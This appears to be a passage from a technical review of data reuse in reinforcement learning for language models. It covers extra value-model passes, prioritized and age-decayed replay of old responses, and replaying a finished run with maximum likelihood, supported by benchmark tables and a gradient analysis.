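Earlier work on video games reused data more for the value function than for the policy. In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) trained agents on procedurally generated games. They made one pass over each batch for the policy, and after every 32 batches they made six more passes over all of that data to train the value function. Those extra passes also trained the policy network to predict value, with a penalty for changing its choice of actions. The method learned from fewer game frames than PPO,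 and the policy needed little reuse while the value function benefited from more. *Spinning Up in Deep RL* has a simpler version. When its KL-based stop ends the policy's training on a batch, the value network still gets all 80 of its updates.

Separating policy and value training is easier with language models, because the value model is usually its own network and training it more doesn't change the policy's weights. verl, the open-source program Lei and colleagues used for their experiments, has separate settings for the number of passes of each model. It can also train the value model alone for some iterations at the start of a run. But by default both models make the same number of passes, and published language-model recipes rarely report different ones. The argument for using different numbers of passes in language models therefore relies on results from games and on the form of the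 loss.

Extra value model updates could be quick to test. In the 582-second PPO step timed in *Unlocking the Critic*, a second update of the value model would add about 26% to the time. Ivison and colleagues, whose value model learned too slowly, spent nearly all their time on generation, so a few more value passes would have added almost no time. This approach doesn't apply to GRPO, which has no value model.

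### Mixing old responses into new batches

Replay spreads the uses of a response over several batches. Arnal and colleagues used it to save up to 40% of the compute. Two other groups have studied which old responses to replay.

Yoo and colleagues add one old response for every two fresh ones, favoring old responses with large positive or negative advantages, and delete any response after ten training steps. Over three random seeds, this raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.61 points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.60 points with 1.7 billion and 1.66 points with 4 billion. The largest gain is the least certain, because scores in the 4-billion-parameter runs had a standard deviation of 2.25 points with replay and 0.98 without. A single run with 8 billion parameters showed no gain.

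The simpler versions of replay did no better than GRPO overall. At four billion parameters, choosing old responses at random and mixing them with new ones in a single pool lowered the average by 0.83 points. Allowing old responses to stay for 60 steps also lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average, from 16.6% to 15.3%.

This kind of replay saved little generation because each step still produced as many new responses as before, and training on the extra old ones raised the training compute by about 29% over 200 steps. When Yoo and colleagues compared the four-billion-parameter runs at equal training compute, replay scored 0.75 points higher on four competition benchmarks and had used 86% as many training prompts as training without replay.

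Preferring large advantages also risks rewarding lucky answers with faulty reasoning more than once. A right answer gets a large advantage when the other responses to the same prompt are wrong, so the buffer favours rare solutions to hard problems, and some of those will be lucky. The advantages also stay fixed at their original values, which introduces a bias that Yoo and colleagues acknowledge they don't correct.

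*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* gradually lowers the priority of responses as they age. A response's priority is the size of its reward times exp(−Δ/τ), where Δ is its age in gradient steps and τ is usually 500, so the priority halves about every 350 steps. The formula comes from an estimate that n old responses with a KL divergence of D from the current policy are as useful as at most n·exp(−D) fresh ones. For example, 512 mathematics responses with a divergence of 5 each are as useful as at most about three fresh ones.

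The experiments used a policy-gradient method without a value model, with two updates on stored responses for each iteration of fresh ones. The table shows each run's best score on four of the seven main tasks.

| Task | No replay | Replay by reward size | With age decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered with a search engine | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| Sokoban, simple version (score from −1 to 3) | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
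| AIME mathematics | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| FrozenLake, a maze shown as images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |

Without the decay, old responses with high priority kept being replayed after they had stopped being useful, and replay did worse than no replay on all seven tasks. Adding the decay gave replay the best score on all seven. The gains were very large on tasks where ordinary training struggled and small elsewhere. Replay did not help on two control tasks that the model could already solve or learned quickly.

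The best decay setting depends on the task. On Sokoban, τ = 500 gave a best score of 2.30, τ = 1,000 gave 1.50, and τ = 1,500 failed as badly as replay without decay. A text version of FrozenLake did best with τ = 1,000. The replay runs made more updates per new response than the runs without replay, so part of the gain may come from extra training that a higher learning rate could have provided.

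### Replaying a finished run

An extreme form of replay uses only old responses. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics for 1,000 steps with a relative of GRPO and saved every batch. They then restarted from the same base model and applied the same algorithm to the saved batches in order. In principle this should repeat the original run, but accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose at first and then fell to nearly zero by step 100. When each token was weighted by its importance ratio, capped at 2, accuracy followed the original run until about step 600 and then dropped sharply.

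Small numerical differences between two runs are enough to start the failure, and the algorithm then enlarges them. Let π be the policy that generated the responses to a prompt, π⁺ the distribution of its correct responses only, and π̂ the policy in training. Sheng and colleagues show that an update without importance ratios increases

$$w\,p\left[-\text{KL}(\pi^{+}\,\|\,\hat\pi) + \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)\right]$$

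where p is the share of correct responses and w is a weight that depends on the algorithm. The first term pulls the model towards correct responses. The second comes from subtracting the average reward, and it pushes the model away from the policy that wrote the responses. While the two policies are identical, that push is exactly zero. Once they differ a little, it drives them further apart, and a larger difference makes a stronger push.

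A model with only two possible responses shows the problem. Suppose the generating policy gave the right response and the wrong one a probability of 0.5 each, and a single parameter of the model controls the choice. The table shows the gradient on that parameter as the probabilities of the model in training move away from 0.5. A positive gradient makes the right response more probable.

| Current probability of the right response | Old responses, no ratio | Old responses, with ratio | Maximum likelihood |
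|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.09 | −0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.01 | −0.49 |

Without the probability ratio, updates keep pushing down the probability of a wrong response just as hard, even when the model has almost stopped giving it. The ratio fixes this when the model makes only one choice. In a long response, per-token ratios fix it only partly, which is consistent with the replay that lasted until step 600.

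The last column shows *maximum likelihood*, which makes the saved responses more probable, whether they are right or wrong. Its gradient is zero when the model matches the policy that generated them and pulls the model back toward that policy when it has moved away. The value model's regression has the same property, and errors shrink during training.

Sheng and colleagues made one maximum likelihood update on each saved batch, in order, without using rewards. The model followed the original learning curve closely throughout, with an average gap of between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points on four benchmarks. When they reversed the order, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 57% to 70% within 100 updates, because training began with batches from the best policy, and then fell back to about 57% as the model trained on progressively earlier batches.

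The whole archive often wasn't necessary. Repeated updates on only the last batch of 4,096 responses brought the same model to within one point of the final result on all three benchmarks tested. A smaller model on school mathematics needed more data. Its gap fell from 5.2 points with the last batch to 0.9 points with the last 50 batches.

Maximum likelihood can't replace PPO's updates during training, because it copies the policy that generated the responses and can't improve on it. On a fresh batch, its average gradient is zero. Replay also requires an original run to generate the responses. The saved responses can be useful for other purposes, though. Sheng and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the responses saved from the larger model's run, and on two mathematics benchmarks it did about as well as a model trained on new responses from the finished policy.

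The formula also suggests that subtracting less than the average reward could help with reuse by weakening the push away from old responses. Lei and colleagues tested a published method of this kind on responses 64 to 79 updates old. It scored 47.2%, about the same as GRPO.
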